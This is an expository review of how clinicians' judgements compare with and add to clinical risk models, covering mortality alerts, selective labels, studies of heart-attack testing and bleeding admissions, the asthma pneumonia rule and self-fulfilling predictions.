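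In a pilot study by Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues (2024), *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, hospitalists in Indiana agreed with all 42 alerts about the risk of death within 30 days, but then rated 17 of the 42 patients as only "mild" risk.

Those ratings were informative. One patient with a mild rating died, compared with 4 of the 17 rated as moderate risk and 4 of the 7 or 8 rated as high (the published tables differ by one patient). These figures give the three-level rating an AUROC of about 0.77. The yes-or-no answers about agreement have an AUROC of 0.5, because they were the same for every patient. With only nine deaths, the 0.77 is very uncertain, but the yes-or-no answers plainly left out something the doctors knew.

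Clinicians are sometimes asked explicitly whether to act. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, clinicians judged 100 of 171 high-risk patients suitable for a conversation about goals in the coming week. The mean predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the rest, so the choice had little to do with the model's estimate. A patient close to death may not need the conversation, for example, because it took place last month.

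### Judging only the patients a model has flagged

Saleska and colleagues also tested whether the hospitalists' answers could improve the prediction of death. Among patients above the alert threshold of 25%, they compared selecting those whose doctor agreed with the alert and selecting those who scored at least 50%. Both methods had AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.57, little better than guessing. Selecting by doctors' agreement captured more of the patients who died, but also more of those who survived.

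This doesn't mean that hospitalists can barely tell who is dying. The alert removes the easy cases before anyone asks the doctor. Take 1,000 hypothetical patients and a model whose estimates match the death rates exactly:

| Model's estimate | Patients | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The model's AUROC is 0.83 across all 1,000 patients but 0.65 among the 100 above the 25% threshold. In the full group, most of the pairs it ranked correctly consisted of a patient who died and a survivor who was obviously at low risk, and the threshold excludes 874 of the 932 survivors. Doctors who judge only these 100 patients also face this harder task, and they might do much better on a whole ward.

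The BJC programme also narrowed the range of patients at the high-risk end. In the early trial, staff contacted physicians about no more than four patients a day, starting with the highest scores. They left out patients who were in intensive care, already had palliative care orders or had limits on resuscitation, which Chi and colleagues acknowledge removed the patients closest to death.

The two filters also removed different shares of the alerts. The hospitalists' disagreements removed about 16% of the answered alerts, while a 50% threshold probably removes more than half, since the median score in the early trial was 0.39. The hospitalists' filter would therefore be expected to keep more of the patients who died. A fairer test would raise the threshold just enough to remove 16% of the alerts, then compare how many of the patients who died were kept by each filter.

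Whether the doctors agreed with the alert was a much better predictor of what they did next. When they agreed, they were far more likely to document a goals-of-care discussion, refer the patient to palliative care or change the code status (the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation). Saleska and colleagues used statistical weighting to adjust for differences between patients, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. A doctor who already planned to discuss goals of care would agree with the alert and then hold the discussion, even if the alert had no effect on the decision.

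The early trial is better evidence that the alerts themselves had an effect, because it compared the alert group with matched patients at hospitals that sent no alerts. Physicians documented a discussion with 60% of the alert group and 16% of the matched patients. Before the programme started, the figures had been 16% and 11%.

### Asking for the reasons

A record of "disagree" alone doesn't show whether the clinician knew something extra, weighed the same facts differently or had spotted a fault. Two studies looked for the reasons by comparing clinicians' judgements with a score case by case, though neither observed a system in live use.

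Sahay, Tonelli and colleagues (2020), in *Risk assessment in patients with functional class II pulmonary arterial hypertension*, studied patients with high blood pressure in the lung arteries and mild symptoms. By telephone, 38 American physicians rated 153 of their own patients as low, intermediate or high risk. A reviewer then applied three published risk scores to the same patients' charts. The physicians' ratings matched the scores in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the score, even though the physicians said guidelines had informed 83% of their ratings. The best match, 54% with a score called COMPERA, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2.

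The scores also differed from one another. COMPERA classified none of the patients as high risk, while a rule from the French registry classified 44% of the 120 patients with enough data as high risk. Whether the physicians appeared to overestimate or underestimate risk therefore depended on the score used for comparison. They rated risk higher than COMPERA did in about 63 of 70 disagreements, but lower than the French rule did in about 58 of 69.

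The researchers analysed reasons only where the physician's rating was lower than a guideline-based score. In 48 such cases with a clear explanation, physicians mostly said that the patient had been stable (69%) or was improving (31%). That could be valuable information that the scores lack, since they use the latest measurements and not the trend. But a patient can be stable and still at high risk. Physicians who ordered heart ultrasounds every 7 to 12 months were more likely to rate patients below the score than those who ordered them every 3 months. They may have missed a decline, or may have scanned less often because their patients were well.

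Only the patients' later health could show whether the doctors or the model judged risk more accurately, and the study did not follow the patients. One of its five authors worked for the drug company Actelion, and the study set out to describe patients who were not receiving a particular class of drug. This connection is a reason to want data on outcomes, because a finding that doctors underestimate risk supports more intensive treatment.

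The other study, *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk* (Eguale, Bastardot and colleagues, 2024), tested a commercial program that looks for opioid use disorder (addiction to opioid drugs). The program sorts patients into three groups: not high risk, high risk, and suspected or actual disorder. The researchers drew 60 patients at random from each group. Two clinicians reviewed each patient's record without knowing which group the program had chosen, then settled any disagreements with each other.

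The program matched the clinicians' final verdict for 126 of the 180 patients, or 70%. The weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.62. Before their discussions, the two clinicians had also agreed with each other for 126 patients. By this count, the program differed from the clinicians about as often as they differed from each other, although a verdict that two people have discussed is more stable than one person's opinion.

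The researchers compared the program's reasoning with the clinicians' in each of the 54 disagreements and usually found more than one cause. In 39 cases, the program and the clinicians had given different weight to the same medication data, such as the dose or a gap between prescriptions. In 30, the clinicians had used information from the written notes that the program did not have, such as a patient's past experience with opioids. Ten cases involved software faults, including wrong dosage units.

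These causes need different remedies. An engineer can correct a dosage unit straight away and may be able to add the notes to the model's inputs. When clinicians and the model weigh the same data differently, someone has to find out which is right. This study could not do so because it treated the clinicians' judgement as correct. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* therefore recommends that people review disagreements before anyone uses them to retrain a model.

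### Missing patients and missing answers

Eguale and colleagues did one thing that a live alert system normally doesn't: they asked clinicians about patients whom the program had not flagged. The clinicians judged 24 of those 60 patients (40%) to be at risk after all. Among the 120 flagged patients, they rejected only 8 (7%). In the full population, 50,405 patients were unflagged and 28,182 flagged, so the sample implies roughly:

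- 0.40 × 50,405 ≈ 20,200 patients whom clinicians would call at risk and the program would not
- 0.067 × 28,182 ≈ 1,900 patients whom the program would call at risk and clinicians would not

More than nine-tenths of these disagreements concern patients who would never trigger an alert, so a hospital that kept only clinicians' replies to alerts would miss them and see 93% agreement. The same weighting lowers the program's sensitivity, measured against the clinicians' verdict, from 82.4% in the sample to 56.6%. Hospitals could find more of these disagreements by occasionally asking clinicians about a patient whom the model rates as low risk.

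These records also leave out unanswered alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. A doctor who didn't respond may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the alert.

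Clinicians who reply may not be typical. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, a study of prompts to cut back diabetes drugs in older people, found that clinicians seldom left comments and that their comments were more often negative than positive. In 2025, Saleska and colleagues reported a 93% response rate at BJC, but the programme had identified 13,976 patients, about eight times the number of alerts in the 2026 analysis of disagreement.

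The clinicians who answered also knew that the model had flagged the patient, and some may have adjusted their opinion to agree with it. In the MARS-ED trial, physicians answered questions about the patient before seeing the score, and the score matched their expectation in less than half of cases. That trial included patients at all levels of risk, so the contrast with 84% agreement at BJC is only weak evidence of how much it matters whether clinicians give their opinion before or after seeing the model's result.

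Care given after an alert can change the outcome, as it can in the studies that wait for the outcome, and this can also distort the records used to train models. The Birmingham clinicians said the predictions had helped them try to prevent a crisis in 19% of cases, but Garriga and colleagues could not confirm that any crisis had been averted. To confirm this, they would have needed clinicians not to act on some warnings, which they considered ethically and legally unacceptable.

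## Past decisions as evidence of clinicians' errors and of what they alone know

Researchers can also study clinicians' judgement without asking them anything by treating each decision to test, admit or discharge a patient as a rough prediction. A physician who sends a bleeding patient home, for example, presumably expects no serious harm in the next few weeks. Hospital records often show what happened next.

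The results suggest that physicians make large, predictable errors about who is at risk, and that the same physicians can also have information about their patients that the models lack.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The main difficulty, known as selective labels, is that some outcomes are recorded only for the patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and a physician tests 40 of them for a blocked heart artery and finds 8 blockages (20%). The other 60 were not tested, so the records are consistent with any total from 8 to 68. If the physician chose whom to test at random, about 12 of the untested patients have a blockage, but if the physician picked out everyone who looked grey and sweaty, perhaps none do.

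A model that learns from the 40 tested patients will give all 100 a risk of 20%. For the 60 untested patients, this estimate appears to conflict with the physician's decision not to test them, and it may be badly wrong. A researcher who treats the model's estimate as the truth assumes that the physician saw nothing useful at the bedside.

Decisions also depend on more than risk. When physicians seem to test the wrong people, it is hard to tell whether they misjudged the risk, knew something that isn't in the record, or had another reason, such as thinking a patient too frail for treatment or standing to gain financially from testing.

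### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, made the best-known attempt. They studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015, and asked whether physicians tested the right patients for a blocked coronary artery. The tests were stress tests, which monitor the heart during exercise or under a drug, and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and looks for a blockage with dye and x-rays. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries a risk of kidney failure and stroke.

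Physicians ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then received a stent (a metal tube that holds the artery open) or had bypass surgery, and the researchers counted their tests as positive.

Their model combined decision trees with a regression and used 16,405 facts about each patient. These included age and sex, the main symptom that staff recorded at triage, and two years of earlier diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers left out everything that staff collected after triage, including the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They trained the model to predict positive results among tested patients, then used it to rank patients who were not in the training data.

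They used the model only to pick out groups of patients where physicians might be going wrong, and then looked at what happened to those groups, so they did not have to assume that the model was right. Physicians were over-testing a group if they tested it and found almost nothing, and under-testing a group if they left it untested and many of its members then had serious heart problems. A poor model would miss some of these groups, but it could not change what happened to the patients.

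Finding both kinds of error would be especially informative. In simplified form, a physician should test when

b > t

and actually tests when

h > t − v

Here b is the patient's true chance of a blockage, h is the physician's estimate of it, t is the risk at which a test becomes worth its cost, and v is whatever the physician gains from testing, such as a fee. If the estimates are accurate (h = b), a fee produces only over-testing, because it leads physicians to test some patients whose risk is below t. Under-testing at the same hospital suggests that the estimates are wrong.

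Clinicians clearly tested too many low-risk patients. In the tenth of tested patients whom the model ranked lowest, about 1% had a positive test, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. From these rates, the researchers calculated that testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which many health systems would consider acceptable. But it cost $1,352,466 per life-year in the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for good value.

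These calculations count a test's value only through the treatment it leads to. They ignore the value of a negative result that lets a physician stop worrying about the heart and look for other causes, so they probably overstate the waste somewhat. This omission is unlikely to explain a 29-fold difference in cost.

### High-risk patients who went untested

Under-testing is harder to show, because of selective labels. Even in the highest-risk group, physicians tested only 38.3% of patients. If the model's estimates were right, testing the remaining high-risk patients in the held-out data would have produced another 2,738 positive tests, about ten times the 266 that physicians found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible.

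The original model went wrong partly because it lacked ECG tracings. When the researchers added the tracings to a new version, for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients and for all the highest-risk untested patients. The physicians had seen those tracings and used them sensibly. A researcher who trusted the original model would have blamed them for missing heart attacks that had not happened.

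So the researchers looked instead at serious heart problems and deaths in the 30 days after the visit. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, which suggests that physicians were right not to test most of them. The rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. The top group was small, probably about 90 patients in the held-out data, so the combined rate of 8.3% for both groups is more reliable. About a third of the events were deaths.

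The death records gave no cause, so some of those deaths may have had nothing to do with the heart. But even without counting deaths, 4.9% of the top group had a dangerous heart rhythm or a heart diagnosis confirmed by a blood test, which is above 2%. The hospital's records would also have missed any survivor who went to a different health system.

Physicians knowingly left some high-risk patients untested, perhaps because they thought them too ill for a stent, but they seem never to have suspected a heart attack in many others. Physicians order an ECG for anyone they suspect of having a heart attack, including patients too frail for surgery, because it is cheap and guides drug treatment. When the researchers excluded everyone who had an ECG, the event rate among the highest-risk quarter fell from 7.5% to 4.3%. When they instead excluded everyone who had a blood test for troponin, a protein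 that damaged heart muscle releases, the rate fell to 6.6%.

The researchers also used a natural experiment. The triage staff on duty affect who gets a test, because one nurse may tell the physician that a patient is sweating while another attributes it to the weather. Patients don't choose their shift, so comparing shifts that test a lot with shifts that test little, at the same hour and on the same day of the week, is a little like a randomised trial. On average, patients on high-testing shifts did no better. But among the patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

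That effect looks too large. Physicians tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, compared with 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If 26 or 27 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, 100 extra tests would prevent more than nine. Yet only about 8 in 100 of these patients would have died that year without the extra tests, and the researchers assume that a stent removes only a quarter of the harm from a blockage. This is a rough check, because the two comparisons may not use exactly the same shifts and physicians may add tests for the sickest patients first. Still, either chance inflated the estimate or patients seen during high-testing shifts also benefited in some other way. The experiment supports the claim that more testing helps high-risk patients, but not a particular number of lives saved.

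The scale of the under-testing is also uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the patients who should have had a test but didn't numbered between 15.6% and 99.5% of those who had one. The researchers repeated the comparison of tests and later events in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. In those visits, 52.6% of tests looked wasteful, and the missed patients numbered at least 17.9% of those tested. The Medicare records contain no ECGs or arrival times, so they are weaker evidence about untested patients.

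For hospitals, cutting tests across the board is a poor remedy. On low-testing shifts, physicians tested fewer low-risk patients (0.4% compared with 3.0%), but they also tested far fewer of the patients at highest risk. In a conservative simulation of better targeting, the total number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the simulated tests were for patients whom physicians had not been testing.

### Why physicians chose the wrong patients

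Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked for patterns in the physicians' errors, in an analysis they call exploratory. They fitted a series of regressions, each with more variables than the last, and compared how well each matched the physicians' decisions and the test results. The model that best matched the decisions had 49 variables, while the one that best matched the test results had 224. Physicians weighted those 49 variables fairly well but seem to have neglected many others that each matter a little.

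This differs from the view of Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who thought that experts do worse than formulas because they overcomplicate things. Both views could be right, since a person can ignore most of the useful facts and still make exceptions too readily.

Physicians also gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Physicians gave too little weight to old laboratory results and vital signs. These comparisons rely on the model's predictions, so selective labels are a problem again. Some patients with chest pain may have looked ill in ways the record doesn't show.

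More experienced physicians ordered fewer tests and matched them better to risk, which fits what the Maastricht trial found about experience.

### Whose expertise is in the model

Garfield's *Knowledge Management Thought Leaders Part 88* reproduces an essay in which the psychologist Gary Klein disputes the comparison between the heart-attack model and the physicians. Klein's main objection is that the model contains "smuggled expertise". He suspects that much of the information in a health record reflects judgement calls by skilled staff, so the model builds on their expertise rather than replacing it.

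A past diagnosis is a physician's opinion, and a triage nurse decides which symptom to write down. A laboratory result exists only because someone ordered the test, and this dependence can also cause models to make errors. Even the outcome that the model predicts, a stent or a bypass, depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat.

But the objection applies mainly to the claim that a computer could work without physicians. Mullainathan and Obermeyer don't claim this; they propose combining the predictions with what physicians know. The borrowed expertise came mostly from earlier visits, and the physician on duty could have looked up much of it. If a group of patients goes untested and 8% of them have a serious event within a month, the charge of under-testing doesn't depend on whose knowledge helped to identify the group.

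Klein also points out that the model learned from outcomes, while emergency physicians rarely find out what happened to their patients and don't get a 30-day follow-up. This explains the errors and suggests that telling physicians how their patients fared could reduce them. He adds that the regression's accuracy levelled off at about 20 variables, few enough to teach. If so, training might close much of the gap without bedside software, though nobody in this debate has tested that.

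He also defends the physicians' rules of thumb, arguing that people who can't see 16,405 variables have to use the information that is available and typical, and that such shortcuts are generally useful. That is a fair point about the word "bias", but physicians who rely on a generally useful shortcut can still send the wrong patients for catheterisation.

### A stricter test for prediction mistakes

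Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to argue separately that frailty, fees and hidden information could not explain their findings. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks more generally what a researcher must assume before calling a decision a prediction mistake. The 2021 working paper of the same title uses heart-attack testing as an example.

The idea is to look for choices that no sensible threshold could produce. Suppose two physicians see similar patients because the rota assigns patients more or less at random. For every 100 patients with a given type of record, physician A tests 10 and finds 3 heart attacks, while physician B tests 30 and finds 6. At least 6 in 100 such patients must be having a heart attack, so A must have missed at least 3 among the 90 untested, or at least 3.3%.

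Now suppose that A also tests some patients with a different type of record, and only 1% of those tests are positive. A is testing these patients, whose average risk is 1%, but not others whose average risk is at least 3.3%. If A tested everyone above a single risk threshold, that threshold would have to be both at most 1% and at least 3.3%, which is impossible. These averages already reflect anything A noticed at the bedside, so private information can't justify the decisions.

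The argument assumes that the researcher can put limits on the missing outcomes, as B's extra tests did here. It also assumes that the difference between the two types of record affects only the risk, and not how much A minds a missed heart attack compared with a needless test. If the untested patients had terminal cancer and the others were young and healthy, A could reasonably use a different risk threshold for testing each group. Rambachan proves that without limits on the missing outcomes, every pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate prediction. Almost every pattern is also consistent with accurate prediction if every recorded characteristic may affect the threshold as well as the risk.

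A physician can therefore fail the test either because the predictions are bad or because the researcher was wrong about what affects the threshold. A physician who passes may still be making mistakes that the data are too limited to reveal.

Rambachan applied the test to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting who will fail to appear in court. At least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too weakly to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where these mistakes occurred did at least as well as the judges. Replacing the judges for every decision could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

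The 20% figure applies to judges, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for physicians. But for physicians too, evidence of predictable mistakes doesn't justify replacing all of their decisions.

### Swapping decisions between similar patients

Researchers can turn the question round and ask whether past decisions contain side information, meaning something that the clinician knows about the patient and that isn't in the model's inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe an expert who has such information but still predicts worse than an algorithm. The outcome depends on

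Y = X + U + noise

where X is in the record and U is visible only to the expert. The algorithm uses X precisely. The expert uses both facts crudely, noting only whether each is above or below zero, and is inconsistent as well. The algorithm can easily be the more accurate of the two, although the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

Their test, ExpertTest, uses a computer to find pairs of patients with identical or nearly identical records. In one such pair, a physician admitted the first patient, who then needed emergency treatment, and discharged the second, who was fine. If the physician knew nothing beyond the record, getting both decisions right was luck, and swapping them should not increase errors on average. To check this, the computer swaps the decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, counts the errors, and repeats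 this many times. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The test doesn't require a model of how physicians think, but it depends on close matching. If the records of the two patients in a pair differ slightly, the physician may have been responding to that difference, and the matches get worse as a researcher includes more pairs.

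Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute bleeding from the stomach or bowel and found strong evidence that physicians used information missing from a standard risk score when deciding whether to admit or discharge them.

### Admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding

The same team gives a much fuller account in a later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), which covers 3,617 patients with this kind of bleeding at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, people who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

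The researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They defined a bad outcome as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or discharge from the emergency department followed by readmission within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome.

| Rule for admitting | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
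| Physician's decision | 86% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The physicians' accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.79 for admitting everyone who scores above 7. They were less accurate mainly because they were more cautious than this cut-off, which is the score's most accurate. Accuracy counts a needless night in hospital as equal to sending home someone who is about to bleed to death. For every 100 patients, the cut-off of 7 would avoid about 35 needless admissions but send home about 11 more people who went on to have a bad outcome, which no emergency department would accept. At the same sensitivity of 0.99, the physicians were slightly more specific than the score.

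Selective labels are a milder problem here than in the heart-attack study, because the emergency physician decides on admission but a specialist usually decides later whether the patient needs an urgent procedure, and the records show whether a discharged patient came back. But an admitted patient is still more likely to get a procedure than one at home whose bleeding stops by itself, which could make admissions look better at predicting bad outcomes than they are.

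### Patients whom the models cannot tell apart

Alur and colleagues first grouped patients who matched on all nine facts, to find out whether the physicians knew anything beyond them. Any link between decisions and outcomes within such a group must come from something other than those facts. But this split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a few patients, so it was impossible to tell where the physicians helped.

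They then grouped patients by total score. For most scores, the patients whom physicians admitted had more bad outcomes than those they sent home. This was true for scores from 6 to 11 and for scores just above and below 2, where the decision is often difficult. So the physicians could distinguish between patients with the same score. A better model using the same nine facts might also do so.

Their compromise is the indistinguishable group, which they define in relation to a whole class of models. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

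|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that average risk may differ between groups, but within a group the models in the class can barely separate the patients who will have the outcome from those who won't.

The method for using physicians' judgement then has four steps:

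1. Choose a class of models and divide past patients into groups that are indistinguishable to all of them.
2. Within each group, collect each physician's decision and the patient's outcome.
3. Fit a simple regression in each group that turns the decision into a risk.
4. For a new patient, find the group, get the physician's decision and read off the risk.

A theorem guarantees how well this does. If Ŷ is the physician's decision or prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, then within each group

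error using Ŷ ≤ error of any model in the class − 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

where "error" is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The proof is short. Within a group, no model can do much better than giving everyone the group's average risk, and 2α covers the little that it might gain. Regressing the outcome on the physician's decision reduces the error of that average by exactly Cov² divided by the variance of Ŷ. A quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov².

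Suppose an indistinguishable group has 100 patients and α is zero. Physicians admit 50, of whom 20 have the outcome, and discharge 50, of whom 5 do. The overall risk is 25%. The best any model can do is give everyone 25%, which has a squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

With the physician's decision, the prediction becomes 40% for an admitted patient and 10% for a discharged one. The squared error is ½(0.4 × 0.6) + ½(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.165. The covariance is 0.20 − (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.075, and 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225, which is exactly the improvement. (It is exact because physicians admitted half the group, which makes the variance ¼.)

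The same example shows how clinicians can predict worse than a model and still improve it. Treated as yes-or-no predictions, the physicians' decisions are right for only 65 of the 100 patients, the 20 admitted with the outcome and the 45 discharged without it. Predicting that nobody will have the outcome is right for 75. The squared error of the raw decisions is 0.35, almost twice the model's. The physicians admit far too many people if accuracy is the goal, but the patients they admit are four times as likely to have the outcome as those they discharge. The regression keeps this ranking of admitted patients above discharged ones and corrects for the excess admissions.

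### How much the physicians' decisions added

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose the class of small decision trees, which sort each patient using at most three questions about the patient's nine facts and total score. This gave seven groups, within which physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes in the 724 patients the researchers had held back, most clearly in one group near the middle of the range.

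Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the overall squared error by only about 6%, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers compared the two confidence intervals, which overlap heavily. Because both methods made predictions for the same patients, comparing the errors patient by patient would have been a more sensitive test.

A hospital could also use the groups to set simple rules for when physicians decide. For each of the seven groups, it can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. (Other systems learn from data which individual patients to pass to a clinician.) The researchers describe two of these 2,187 policies in detail.

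The cautious policy automatically admits everyone in the highest-risk group, where predicted risk is at least 90%, and leaves all other decisions to physicians. It automates 7.6% of decisions but changes none of them in these data, because physicians admitted all of those patients. At best, it could prevent a physician from mistakenly sending such a patient home in the future.

Under the bolder policy, physicians are consulted only about the group where their judgement added most, and the other 86% of decisions are automated. Among patients who had no bad outcome, the share admitted falls from 77.0% to 53.6%, but sensitivity also falls, from 99.7% to 97.4%. Across the 724 patients, that is roughly 100 fewer needless admissions and about seven more people sent home who went on to have a bad outcome. International guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, and the researchers warn that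 the policy may be unsuitable for real use.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the physicians. Admitting everyone who scores above 2 is nearly as good as the bolder policy. It has a sensitivity of 97% and admits about 57% of the patients who don't need admission. The comparison may also overstate the bolder policy's advantage, because the researchers tried all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients and picked the ones that looked best.

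In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the same method to chest x-rays and found a clearer benefit. The task was to detect atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung. Physicians were no better than the models on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. Selective labels matter less in this task because a physician's reading can't change whether the lung has already collapsed.

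These studies compared physicians with particular models, so they don't prove that physicians know something a computer never could. The bleeding study tested only whether physicians' decisions reflected something that small decision trees couldn't learn from nine facts and a score. A physician who admits a patient because their medication list includes blood thinners is using information that the score leaves out, but the list is in the hospital's computer. In the heart-attack study, physicians had the ECG and the original model didn't, but the researchers were able to add it. If a hospital gave the model the rest of the record and repeated the test, whatever the physicians' decisions still added would be a better measure of what only they know.

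## What models learn from medical records that clinicians would reject

A clinician and a model can disagree about a patient because the clinician knows something the record leaves out, or because the clinician is wrong. Past decisions contain evidence of both. Sometimes the problem is the model, which may estimate something other than what the clinician has in mind, or may have learned a pattern that holds in old records but is unsafe to act on. The usual accuracy tests can miss both of these problems because researchers often test a model on patients who received the same kind of care as the patients it learned from.

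### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for a regression formula. The team still decided against trying them on patients because of something it had found in another model.

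That other model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The rule described the data correctly, although clinicians would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, adds that these patients also tend to get care sooner.

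Invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 8% of asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care, 25% would die if they went home, and 11% of other patients die under usual care. A model trained on the records learns that asthmatic patients die less often than others, 8% against 11%. It can't learn the 25%, because hardly any asthmatic patients were sent home. A hospital that uses the model to choose whom to send home will choose asthmatic patients ahead of others, which will roughly triple their risk of death.

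The model estimates

P(death | the patient's recorded facts, usual care)

but the decision depends on

P(death | the patient's recorded facts, sent home)

A doctor who calls asthma dangerous means the second probability, so the doctor and the model can both be right. The first probability is the correct one for some purposes, such as forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die next winter if care stays the same. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 8% estimate more precise, and testing the model on patients held back from training would confirm it.

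The project's researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern in a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get faster treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they are. The team chose the less accurate regression, in which anyone can see and change the weight on asthma.

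Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the regression's 0.843. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early, aggressive treatment explains the last two patterns too, but they had not yet checked, which would require comparing how soon and how intensively hospitals treated those patients. A pattern that surprises doctors might also be a real effect they didn't know about.

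### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The pneumonia team stopped before any patient was harmed. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when a hospital uses such a model, and whether its routine checks would reveal the harm.

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

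With 100 patients in each group and some invented survival figures, the results might be:

| Policy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC improves, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the model was a success.

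A model that helps patients can also appear to get worse. Suppose it divides 200 untreated people into a high-risk half, of whom 30 will have a heart attack without treatment, and a low-risk half, of whom 10 will. A clinic gives the high-risk half a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the two halves now have more similar heart attack rates, so the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. The clinic might then abandon the model because of its lower score.

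Calibration gives a better signal, but it is awkward to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then for every type of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. In the Maastricht trial, physicians who saw the risk score changed the treatment plan for one patient in 644. With so few changes, using the score could hardly have upset its calibration or helped patients.

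In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But the hospital might respond by refitting the model, and the new estimate of 30% would make withholding treatment look even more sensible.

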